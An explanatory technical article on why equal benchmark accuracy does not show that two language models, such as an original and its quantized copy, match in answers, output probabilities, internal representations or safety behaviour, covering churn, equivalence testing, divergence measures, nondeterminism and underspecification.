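# Equal benchmark accuracy as a test of whether two models' representations match

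## What it can mean for two models to match

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model's benchmark accuracy is the share it answers correctly. People who build and buy AI models use this number to decide whether one model can replace another. Developers face this decision whenever they compress a model, train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation) or retrain it on newer data. Equal accuracy is easy to establish, but whether it also shows that the two models behave alike, or work alike internally, depends on what "alike" means for the purpose at hand.

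Quantization stores a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at lower precision. Qwen2.5-32B is a language model with about 32 billion weights, and storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks them from roughly 64 gigabytes to 16. *ACE-Compression* (2026), an evaluation of compressed language models, tested three such 4-bit copies on C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. The original answered 88.2% correctly, and the copies answered 87.7%, 87.2% and 87.0%. Given those scores, many developers who want to rent less hardware would replace the original with a copy.

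But the developer probably relies on more than the old model's answers to exam questions. They may also have a safety evaluation that took months, a set of harmful requests that the model reliably declines, and monitoring software that reads the model's internal state. Each of these requires the copy to match the original in a different way.

### Layers and representations

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The new list is the layer's representation of the input. Its entries are called activations, one for each unit in the layer. For n inputs, a layer with d units produces an n-by-d matrix of activations. The last layer of a language model turns the list it receives into a probability for every token (a word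 or piece of a word) that could come next.

A benchmark score leaves out almost all of this. It is the fraction of questions for which the option the model ranked highest is correct.

In research on models' internals, a feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to an interpretable property, such as whether a request is harmful. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect such a property from the activations.

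### Six levels of match

| Level of match | What has to agree | A use that needs this much and no more |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | The share of items answered correctly | Drawing up a shortlist of models to test further |
| Same answers | The answer to each item | Swapping the model behind a service that gives one answer per question |
| Same output probabilities | The probability of each answer or next token, on the prompts tested | Keeping a rule that sends low-confidence answers to a person |
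| Same outputs on every possible input | The whole function from input to output | Carrying over a safety evaluation |
| Same information in the representation | What a reader of the activations could learn about the input | Retraining a probe for the same property on the new model |
| Same features used in the same way | The interpretable directions and their effect on the output | Carrying over an explanation of why the model refuses a request |

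Customers of an online model cannot see what the seller is running, but they can test whether its output probabilities agree with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) draws completions from both on the same prompts, then tests whether the two sets could have come from one distribution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) ran this test on three unofficial resellers and found that what one of them sold as GPT-5 gave outputs statistically distinct from the official model's on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. Some purposes don't require this level of agreement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) describes a 2025 argument that a faster way of generating text need not reproduce the model's exact probabilities, so long as it avoids the few token substitutions that would change the final outcome.

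*Real Money, Fake Models* itself cautions that a pass on that test shows nothing beyond the evaluated samples. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, so no feasible number of tests can show that two models with the same probabilities on the tested prompts will give the same outputs on every possible input. A safety evaluation strictly needs a match on every input, since the dangerous input may be one that no tester tried.

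Regulators have had to accept a weaker kind of match. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model if (1) the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario, (2) the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks (within a negligible margin of error), and (3) the provider knows of no difference, for instance in architecture, propensities or safety mitigations, that would materially raise the risk. Such a model does not need evaluation by independent outsiders. The benchmark condition is a sensible limit on capability, because a model that scores no higher is presumably no better at designing a weapon. But it would not detect a copy that has stopped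 refusing some requests. The third condition covers that case only if the provider knows about the change.

The first four levels in the table form a hierarchy, because two models with the same outputs on every input also have the same probabilities, answers (apart from sampling randomness) and score. The two internal levels do not simply extend this hierarchy, since two models can compute the same function through different internal computations, and models with identical activations at some layer can still differ after that layer.

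### Why comparing activations number by number fails

A layer's representation can change without changing the function the model computes. Suppose a layer has two units, which respond to some input with the values 2 and 5, and the next layer weights them by 1 and 3. The result is 2×1 + 5×3 = 17. Swapping the two units along with their weights changes the layer's values to (5, 2), but the result is still 17. Multiplying the first unit by ten instead, and dividing its weight by ten, changes the values to (20, 5) and again gives 17. Rotating both original pairs by a quarter turn changes the activations to (−5, 2) and the weights to (−3, 1), which gives 15 + 2 = 17.

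In general, if h is the row of activations, W is the next layer's weights and Q is a rotation matrix, then (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, because QQᵀ is the identity. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) works this out for a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and confirms that the function changes unless the later weights are adjusted to undo the rotation.

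How much a network's representations can change without affecting its output depends on its architecture. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the possible changes. Units can swap places in any layer that applies the same nonlinear function to each of them. Units can be rescaled if the function is one like ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so that doubling the input doubles the output. An arbitrary invertible matrix can be applied only where the computation is purely linear. In a transformer, the vector that each block reads from and adds to can be rotated if the normalisation step only divides by the vector's length, since rotation doesn't change the length. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that other common components, such as LayerNorm and bias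 terms, restrict the possible changes further.

The quantization method *QuaRot* (2024) deliberately rotates a model's activations to spread out extreme values, which are hard to round accurately. It folds the opposite rotation into the weights, so the model's output is unchanged before rounding. The survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) reports that large models such as Llama-2 show virtually no drop in accuracy when rounded to 4 bits this way. *ConQuR* (2026) builds on the same mechanism and optimises the rotation. A developer who subtracted a rotated 4-bit copy's activations from the original's would find large differences, and might reject a copy that answers almost identically.

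But the same developer would be wrong to keep using an old probe, because a probe reads a fixed direction, and after the rotation that direction encodes something else. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed this in small linear networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They let the weights drift at random while holding the outputs on the task fixed, and a linear decoder trained on the starting representation soon stopped working. The information was still there, but in different coordinates, so the developer has to retrain the probe or rotate it to match.

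Every comparison of representations therefore has to choose which differences to ignore. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the measures in use, list six families of changes that researchers commonly disregard:

- reordering the units;
- rotating or reflecting the whole space (this includes reordering);
- scaling everything by one positive factor;
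- applying any invertible linear map;
- shifting every activation vector by the same constant vector;
- applying any affine map, meaning an invertible linear map followed by a shift.

A comparison that ignores too few differences raises false alarms, as with the rotated copy, but ignoring too many is just as bad. Some researchers favour disregarding every invertible linear map, since the next linear layer could undo it. Klabunde and colleagues relay the objection that when a layer has more units than the test has inputs, all full-rank representations count as equivalent. A layer of a large language model has thousands of units, so a comparison on a few hundred prompts would show a perfect match between almost any two models. Even rotation is not always safe to ignore. If one axis has its own meaning, for example running from "dark" to "bright", a rotation destroys the meaning that users of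 that axis rely on.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) offers some evidence about which differences arise in practice. It hypothesizes that separately trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation. The largest model in its experiments has 70 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the one in the example above.

### Functional and representational similarity

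Klabunde and colleagues sort these comparisons into two kinds. Functional similarity is agreement in the models' outputs, and representational similarity is agreement in how their inner layers encode the same inputs. Outputs are easier to compare because their entries have a fixed meaning. For example, the third column is "answer C" for both models. A comparison of outputs should therefore not ignore a reordering of the columns, because it would then count a model that is certain of A as agreeing with one that is certain of C.

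If two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But models with matching outputs may still use dissimilar representations, and their outputs may match on one set of inputs only because those inputs were easy.

In an extreme case, Braun and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images, displayed as a picture, looked like two elephants. The network's predicted label stayed the same for every image in the training set. Differences between networks that give the same output cannot always be removed by a rotation. For example, adding units whose outgoing weights are zero changes how similar any two inputs look inside the layer but leaves the output untouched. Ordinary training would not produce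 the elephants, which took deliberate optimisation, but they show that correct labels alone constrain a network's internal activations very little.

### Fine tasks and coarse tasks

The two kinds of similarity are nonetheless related, and Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, work out how. They take functional similarity in a broader sense, as agreement in what two representations allow a later layer to predict. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two models' representations of an input X, and let Y be a task, meaning something to predict from X. The representations are functionally similar for Y when

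I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, and the equation means that someone who has one of the representations learns nothing more about Y from the other.

Let Y′ be a coarser task than Y, one whose answer follows from the answer to Y. If Z₂ adds nothing to Z₁ about Y, it cannot add anything about Y′ either, so similarity on a fine-grained task guarantees similarity on every coarser one. The finest task is to reconstruct the input itself. Almudévar and Ortega define two representations as similar when they hold equal information about the input, and such representations are therefore functionally similar for every task derived from it. Similarity on a coarse task guarantees neither similarity on a finer task nor equal information about the input, because two models can both keep what the coarse task needs and discard different parts of the rest.

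A two-line example shows where a benchmark belongs in this scheme:

> Y, the breed in the photograph: beagle, poodle, Siamese, Persian
> Y′, the animal in the photograph: dog, dog, cat, cat

A layer that preserves only whether the animal is a dog or a cat is enough for 100% accuracy on Y′, the dog-or-cat task, as is a layer that preserves the breed. On Y, the breed task, the first layer allows at most 50% accuracy if the four breeds are equally common. A benchmark is coarser than the work of a deployed model in roughly the same way that Y′ is coarser than Y. Answering a question with four options requires at most two bits of information about a prompt that may be a page long. Equal accuracy does not even show that two models are similar on this coarse task, since two models that both score 88% may fail on different questions.

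Almudévar and Ortega checked the pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs sorted into 100 fine classes, which are grouped into 20 coarse ones. They kept the trained networks the same and changed only the task. Similarity on the coarse classes was at least as high as on the fine ones in almost all cases, and they attribute the rare exceptions to noise in training.

It would be natural to conclude that a developer should simply establish equal information about the input and collect the guarantee for every task. For language models this turns out to be nearly free, and so nearly worthless. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard decoder-only transformer, different prompts almost surely produce different representations at the last token. In principle, then, that one vector identifies the whole prompt.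 The result holds after any finite amount of training, and it holds before training starts. A capable model and a randomly initialised one thus carry the same information about the prompt, and by the definition above they are functionally similar for every task one could derive from it. (Quantization is one of the few things that can break the theorem's assumptions, so the compressed copy does not even get this guarantee automatically.)

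The definition assumes that a later layer can extract any information present in a representation, however well hidden. Almudévar and Ortega therefore restate their results for *usable* information, which is the information that a reader of limited power, such as a linear probe, can extract. The one-way implications still hold, provided the allowed readers meet certain conditions, but whether two representations match now depends on the reader. They may differ for a reader that can only rotate them and be identical for one that can apply any affine map.

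High scores on geometric measures do not provide this guarantee. One popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. In simple fully connected networks, Almudévar and Ortega found that CKA closely tracked how well a rotation and a rescaling could turn one representation into the other (R² = 0.937). They still class it as an empirical proxy. Their implication requires a lossless mapping between the representations, and a CKA of 0.95 on a sample of inputs does not prove that one exists. All their experiments used image classifiers, and they measured functional similarity as a ratio of accuracies, which is also a benchmark score. A property that a layer encodes weakly, or on only one input in ten thousand, can be lost in the mapping with little effect on such a score.

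## Comparing answers item by item when the scores are equal

The cheapest check beyond the score itself uses data the developer already has, namely which questions each model got right. Suppose an original and its compressed copy both answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Matching their results question by question might give this table:

| | Copy correct | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 860 | 40 |
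| Original wrong | 40 | 60 |

The accuracy gap is the difference between the two cells where exactly one model is correct, divided by the number of questions. Here it is zero. Churn is the sum of the same two cells divided by the number of questions, here 80 out of 1,000, or 8%.

Equal scores make the two cells equal but barely limit their size. Each model has 100 wrong answers, so neither cell can exceed 100, and churn can be anything from 0 to 20%. If the two models made their errors independently, churn would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, close to the maximum. In general, for accuracies p and q, churn lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. One 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-32B scored 87.7% on C-Eval, and the original scored 88.2%. Those scores are compatible with any churn from 0.5% to 24.1%.

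Churn can only be interpreted alongside the models' accuracies. Two unrelated models would show 18% churn if both were 90% accurate, but 50% if both were 50% accurate. Churn also doesn't count differences within the bottom-right cell, where both models are wrong but may have chosen different wrong answers.

### Why gains and losses cancel

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure for compressed language models and called it "flips". They compared six ways of quantizing a model on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the 16-bit original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. Only one of the six methods, which kept the weights at 8 bits and the activations at 16, caused few flips. When they deleted a model's last layers, flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, while accuracy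 hardly changed. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised their multiple-choice figures by 20–40%.

It is surprising that quantization corrects as many answers as it spoils, because a capable model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and when a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, only one of the three other options is correct. But quantization adds only small errors to the model's probabilities, so it mostly changes answers where the top option has a small lead over the runner-up, and those answers are disproportionately wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Llama-2-70B's average lead was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

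If the original gets 60% of the questions right, the method makes roughly 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 percentage points of correct answers wrong and changes 0.132 × 40 = 5.3 points of wrong answers. If 40% of those changed answers become correct, the copy gains back 2.1 points. Its accuracy then drops by only 0.9 points, but churn is 3.0 + 2.1 = 5.1%.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, put the same idea into a formula. They studied reward models, which score candidate answers and are used to choose between them. They treated quantization as random noise on the difference between two scores, with standard deviation σ, so that

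P(decision changes) = Φ(−lead/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the lead is now a difference in scores. A decision with a lead of one σ changes 16% of the time, and one with a lead of two σ about 2% of the time. The formula overestimated the total number of changes in all 30 of their settings with ordinary reward models, and it broke down for language models used as judges. But it does account for small models being more fragile. In one family, the share of decisions with a lead under two σ fell from 25% at 0.6 billion weights to 7% at 8 billion.

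Harmful and helpful changes often cancel out, but they don't always. One of their reward models scored 88.41% before quantization and 88.38% after, with 60 decisions made worse and 59 made better. In the smallest model, a cruder 4-bit method made 258 decisions worse and 110 better. The balance also depends on the questions. When Shewale and colleagues gave reward models persuasive wrong solutions to math problems, one method produced 146 harmful changes and 54 helpful ones in the models below 8 billion weights. Another method, tried on a different model family, shifted the balance toward helpful changes.

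Shewale and colleagues write that "churn is not damage", since a change on a question where the model was guessing may do no harm. They used original and quantized reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions. Depending on the pair, the two models picked different solutions for 15–66% of problems, but the final answer differed for only 3–10%. Churn on the benchmark predicted which pairs would differ most in their picks, but the change in accuracy did not do so reliably. Dutta and colleagues found that models with many flips also wrote noticeably worse replies in a test of open-ended conversation.

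A developer should therefore look at which answers changed and how confident the original model was in them. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, did this for two models built to choose one option from a fixed list. The smaller model's original version gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the questions, and these questions accounted for 86% of the decisions that the most disruptive 4-bit version changed. That version also changed 11 of the 18,125 decisions on which the original was at least 90% confident. A developer shouldn't average those 11 in with the rest, because small random changes to near-ties don't explain them.

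### Churn in published results

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how common this is, using public records of item-level results to compare compressed models with their originals on 1,707 combinations of model and task. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median accuracy gap of 2.2 points. The two accuracies were identical in 145 combinations, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, the compressed model missed 34 that the original got right and got 34 right that the original missed.

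These records cover only models that people chose to submit or publish, so they are not a random sample, but they do allow a comparison between generations of compression. Among volunteers' copies of models from 2023, median churn was 13.7% and the median gap was 2.6 points. Among one company's later releases, median churn was 4.8% and the median gap was 0.9 points. The later compression had about a third of the effect on both measures, but the ratio of churn to gap was 5.2 in both groups.

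Singh also compared two popular methods of 4-bit quantization, GPTQ and AWQ. Both use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and he gave both the same samples. One test used Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Averaged over five samples of text, the GPTQ copy scored 74.28% and the AWQ copy 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. But 9.12% of the questions were right only for GPTQ and 8.54% only for AWQ, so churn was 17.66%. Two models with these accuracies and independent errors would have churn of about 38%, so the churn between these two copies of one model was almost half that.

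This was the most extreme of his eight tests, but the median ratio of churn to gap across all eight was still 12.7. In five of them, including this one, changing the sample of text changed which method won. Singh's explanation is that two methods with the same number of bits are closer to each other in accuracy than either is to the original, so their gains and losses cancel more completely.

### Testing for equivalence rather than for a difference

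The usual statistical test for such data, McNemar's test, checks whether the counts in the two cells where only one model is right differ by more than chance would explain. A non-significant result doesn't show that the models are equivalent, because a benchmark with few questions can miss even a large difference. With 100 questions and 12% churn, the test would miss a copy that is truly 5 points worse about seven times in ten.

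Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the standard remedy, which came from the testing of cheaper versions of existing drugs. The developer first declares a margin m, the largest gap that would still be acceptable. The procedure, called TOST (two one-sided tests), then tries to reject two hypotheses:

- the copy is worse than the original by m or more;
- the copy is better than the original by m or more.

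If the data reject both at the 5% level, the developer can conclude that the true gap is smaller than m in either direction. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and +m. The margin has to come before the results, since otherwise it can be widened until the copy passes. (None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh examined had declared one.)

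The width of the interval depends on churn. Each question counts as +1 if only the copy gets it right, −1 if only the original does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the accuracy gap, and their variance is churn minus the gap squared, which is nearly equal to churn when the gap is small. Over n questions, the standard error of the gap is then about √(churn/n).

For a single run of 1,000 questions with the GSM8K figures above, the standard error is √(0.1766/1,000), or 1.33 points. The 90% interval is 0.58 ± 1.645 × 1.33, or −1.6 to +2.8 points in GPTQ's favour. It includes zero, so the run shows no significant difference. It also extends past 2, so the run fails to show equivalence at a 2-point margin. Most published comparisons also show neither a significant difference nor equivalence. Among the later releases in Singh's records, 17% of comparisons established equivalence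 within 2 points, 6% found a significant difference, and 78% did neither.

The approximation √(churn/n) is good enough for planning. More careful intervals for paired right-or-wrong results are available for a final conclusion. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses one of these, Newcombe's interval, with a margin of 3 points to compare a fast and a slow setting of robot-control models on matched trials.

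### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions needed follows from the same standard error:

n = ((z₁ + z₂)/m)² × churn.

Here z₁ is 1.645, for tests at the 5% level, and z₂ sets the power, the chance that two truly equivalent models pass. Singh uses z₂ = 0.8416 for 80% power, assuming the true gap is zero. For the GSM8K pair and a 2-point margin, this gives (2.4865/0.02)² × 0.1766, or 2,730 questions.

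That number is too low. The value 0.8416 leaves a 20% chance of failure in one direction, and it would be right if only one of the two tests were likely to fail. When the true gap is zero, chance can just as easily push the result too far in the other direction, which adds another 20%. With 2,730 questions the models would therefore pass only about 60% of the time. For 80% power, each direction may contribute only a 10% chance of failure, which requires z₂ = 1.2816 and about 3,780 questions. Lakens gives the formula in this form, and Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, likewise splits the chance of failure in half when the true difference is zero. All of Singh's sample sizes need the same correction, an increase of about 39%:

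| Comparison, with a 2-point margin | Churn | Questions according to Singh | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science), typical compressed copy | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K, typical compressed copy | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU, typical compressed copy | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| GSM8K, the GPTQ and AWQ copies above | 17.7% | 2,730 | about 3,780 |

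The correction doesn't affect Singh's main point, that the number of questions needed depends on churn and not directly on difficulty. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions because compression changes fewer of its results. The correction also doesn't affect his argument for matching results question by question. Treating the two models' results as unrelated samples would typically require about four times as many questions.

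Halving the margin m quadruples the required number of questions n. The number also rises if the true gap isn't zero. If the GPTQ copy really is 0.58 points better, only 1.42 points of the margin remain, and the test needs about 5,400 questions. The GSM8K test set has only 1,319. With churn of 17.66% and a true gap of zero, that is enough only for a margin of at least about 3.4 points.

Passing an equivalence test (TOST) shows only that the accuracy gap is within the chosen margin. Blagojevich and Sunderland ran a 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-weight model on 31,275 questions, and its accuracy was 0.02 points lower than the original's, with a 95% interval for the change from −0.20 to +0.16. This result would pass TOST with a margin of 0.25 points. Yet the copy got 436 questions wrong that the original got right, and 430 right that the original got wrong. A larger question set makes TOST easier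 to pass but does not reduce the copy's churn.

A developer who needs the same answers as well as the same score should set a separate limit on churn. One test against that upper limit is enough, because churn can't be too low. In this example, churn is 866 out of 31,275, or 2.8%, and the upper 95% confidence bound is about 2.9%. The copy would meet a limit of 3% but not one of 2%.

### Comparing output probabilities

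Right-or-wrong results ignore any change in probability that leaves the top answer in place. They are also unavailable for ordinary text, where no next word is "correct". The developer can instead give both models the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token at every position. Let p(v) be the original's probability for token v and q(v) the copy's. Two common measures of the distance between them are

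KL divergence = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

total variation = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|,

where each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Developers usually report the average over all positions. Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and is the most by which the two models can disagree about the probability of any set of tokens. KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It has no upper limit, and it weighs heavily any token that the original considers likely and the copy considers very unlikely.

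Neither total variation nor KL divergence alone determines whether the top token changes at a given position. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If their probabilities go from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.49 and 0.51, total variation is 0.03, KL divergence is 0.002, and the top token changes. If they go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.80 and 0.20, total variation is 0.15, KL divergence is 0.09, and the top token stays the same.

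Averaged over many positions, though, total variation is a good guide to how often the top-ranked token changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares 19 models with 802 altered copies, produced mostly by quantizing, pruning (setting some weights to zero), removing layers or adding noise. It counts token flips, the positions at which the original and the copy rank different tokens first. The share of flipped tokens divided by total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore usually means that the top token has changed at about 3% of positions.

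KL divergence has no such fixed conversion to token flips. When a model changes slightly, each top token's lead over the runner-up shifts in proportion to the change, but KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Token flips therefore rise roughly with the square root of KL divergence. The ratio of flips to that square root varied about fourfold across combinations of model and text.

Most of that variation comes from averaging before taking the root. If every token in a text has a KL divergence of 0.01, the average is 0.01 and the average of the square roots is 0.1. If a quarter of the tokens have a divergence of 0.04 and the rest have none, the average is still 0.01, but the average of the square roots is only 0.05, so we would expect about half as many flips. Solutions to mathematics problems resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account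 for most of the divergence. The same average KL divergence therefore means fewer token flips on mathematics than on ordinary prose.

KL divergence is less reliable for ranking copies by flip rate when they come from different models and are tested on different texts, which matters when a developer compares figures from different reports. Felicio found that, for such pairs with flip rates at least 10% apart, KL divergence ranked the two copies in the wrong order 10.8% of the time, and total variation 1.3%. For copies of one model tested on one text, KL divergence was wrong only 0.2% of the time. That fits Dutta and colleagues' finding that KL divergence and flips ranked compressed models almost identically on MMLU (a correlation of 0.98).

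Felicio observed the ratio near one but did not prove it. She proved a weaker result, that a token can flip only if total variation at that position is at least half the original's lead. This bound allows several times more flips than she observed. In a later test on models outside the main study, the median ratio fell to 0.91 for one model on computer code. She also measured every token on a fixed text, whereas in use a single flipped token changes everything the model writes after it.

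Neither distance shows whether a change made the model better or worse. Felicio pruned one small model, Gemma-3-4B, by two methods that gave the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same share of token flips. One copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Output probabilities are a sensitive test of whether a copy has changed, but the developer still needs the right-or-wrong table to find out whether the change did harm.

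### How much a model disagrees with itself

All these comparisons assume that the original would give the same answers if it ran again, but often it doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that online language models give varying outputs even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its top token. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on details such as how many requests the server handles at once. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites variation of up to 9% in accuracy on a mathematics competition when one model ran under 12 combinations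 of hardware and batch size.

A model's disagreement with itself sets a noise floor, below which a developer can't attribute a difference to compression. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured it by restarting the same model with the same settings and counting how many of 2,400 decisions changed. They then compared this with the effect of quantization, using vLLM and llama.cpp, two widely used programs for running language models. Their counts include changes from one wrong answer to another:

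| What changed between the two runs | Decisions changed, 9-billion-weight model | Decisions changed, 27-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, 16-bit, llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, 16-bit, vLLM | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, 8-bit, vLLM | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, 4-bit, vLLM | 20 | 22 |
| Requests handled 8 at a time instead of singly | 8 | 15 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

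The effect of 4-bit quantization is far above the floor. An 8-bit version in llama.cpp's own format changed only 21 and 25 decisions, about as many as restarting the 4-bit model in vLLM. But llama.cpp's floor is zero, so those changes are clearly real. The floor depends on the program, the model and the number of bits, so a developer can't use a floor from someone else's report.

To measure the floor, which is the number of decisions that differ between repeat runs of the same model, the developer should run the original and the copy in the same program, with the same questions and settings, then restart each and run it again. One repeat may not be enough. Three runs of the 4-bit version of the 27-billion-weight model differed from one another by 4, 22 and 22 decisions, and Blagojevich and Sunderland advise reporting the largest difference. They also advise against changing the program and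 the number of bits together, because the two effects partly cancel on some questions and add up on others. For the same reason, the developer should compare the copy's changes with the floor rather than subtract the floor from them.

Subtracting the models' churn against themselves does work when they choose answers at random by design, as most chatbots do, and the runs are independent. Suppose the original gets a question right with probability a and the copy with probability b. One run of each will differ in correctness with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two runs of the original will differ with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of the copy with probability 2b(1 − b). Subtracting the average of these two self-churn rates from the churn between the models leaves (a − b)², which is zero exactly when the models are equally likely to get the question right. If both are right half the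 time, the churn between them on that question will be 50%, but so will each model's churn against itself.

Output probabilities also have a noise floor. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) measured a KL divergence of 0.17–0.22 nats per 768-token sequence between runs of one model that added numbers in different orders. That is under 0.0003 nats per token, well below the effect of typical 4-bit quantization. vLLM can remove this noise by fixing the order of addition, but in one test that cut its speed to 55% of normal.

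The floor is harder to measure for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, because a small early difference can change every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran software agents ten times each and found that their scores varied even at temperature 0, enough that a reported improvement of 2–3 points could be chance. On a benchmark of calls to software tools, *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that the difference between two runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Both figures describe total scores, where gains on some items offset losses on others, so the share of items whose results change between runs must be at least as large and is probably larger.

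The scoring software can add more variation than any of this. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's GSM8K accuracy on the same outputs rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If the original model's results come from an old report and the copy's from a new run, a different extraction rule may account for most of the churn between them.

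## Testing safety behaviour and unfamiliar inputs directly

Comparing two models' answers question by question shows how often they agree on a benchmark. The developer also needs to know how the new model handles inputs unlike the benchmark's, such as a request for help with a crime, a recording in an unfamiliar accent or a question about the model's own preferences. Benchmark results don't show this, because training can produce many models that do equally well on the benchmark but behave differently on other inputs.

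### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Held-out data come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. If the procedure selects only for good performance on such data, arbitrary details determine which of these models it returns. One such detail is the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

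D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained in the same way often behave quite differently from one another once conditions change. An older explanation for failures in use is that the training data contain a misleading cue. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. This explanation is incomplete, because a misleading cue alone should make models trained in the same way fail in the same way.

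In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, five times on the same text with different seeds. They then trained 20 copies of each of the five on a specific task, which made 100 models. The task was to decide which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, and all 100 models got between 96.0% and 96.5% right on held-out sentences. They then gave the models sentences built from another research group's templates, in which one of the nouns was a profession and the wording alone settled the answer. They measured how much each model's probability for the profession changed when the pronoun switched between male and female, and correlated that change with the share of women in the profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. A model's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much it relied on gender stereotypes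 (a rank correlation of 0.08).

The same thing happened with fifty copies of an image classifier that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary images, but to 51% of the images in a collection showing everyday objects in unusual settings. A developer who measured disagreement only on the ordinary images would have underestimated disagreement on the unusual ones by a factor of three.

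### Seeds in current language models

These models are small and old, but the effect persists in newer ones. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-transcribing language model to 460 hours of clearly read audiobooks six times, each with a different seed. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a large collection of recordings by volunteers. The version with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice. A model four times as large showed the same pattern with three seeds, with differences of up to 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

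Ginjala and colleagues also measured gaps in error rate between groups of speakers. They compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio, and the seed mattered relatively less when the training data was more varied. The seed had the larger effect on 23 of 30 measures with 460 hours of clean speech, but on only 6 with 960 hours that included harder recordings.

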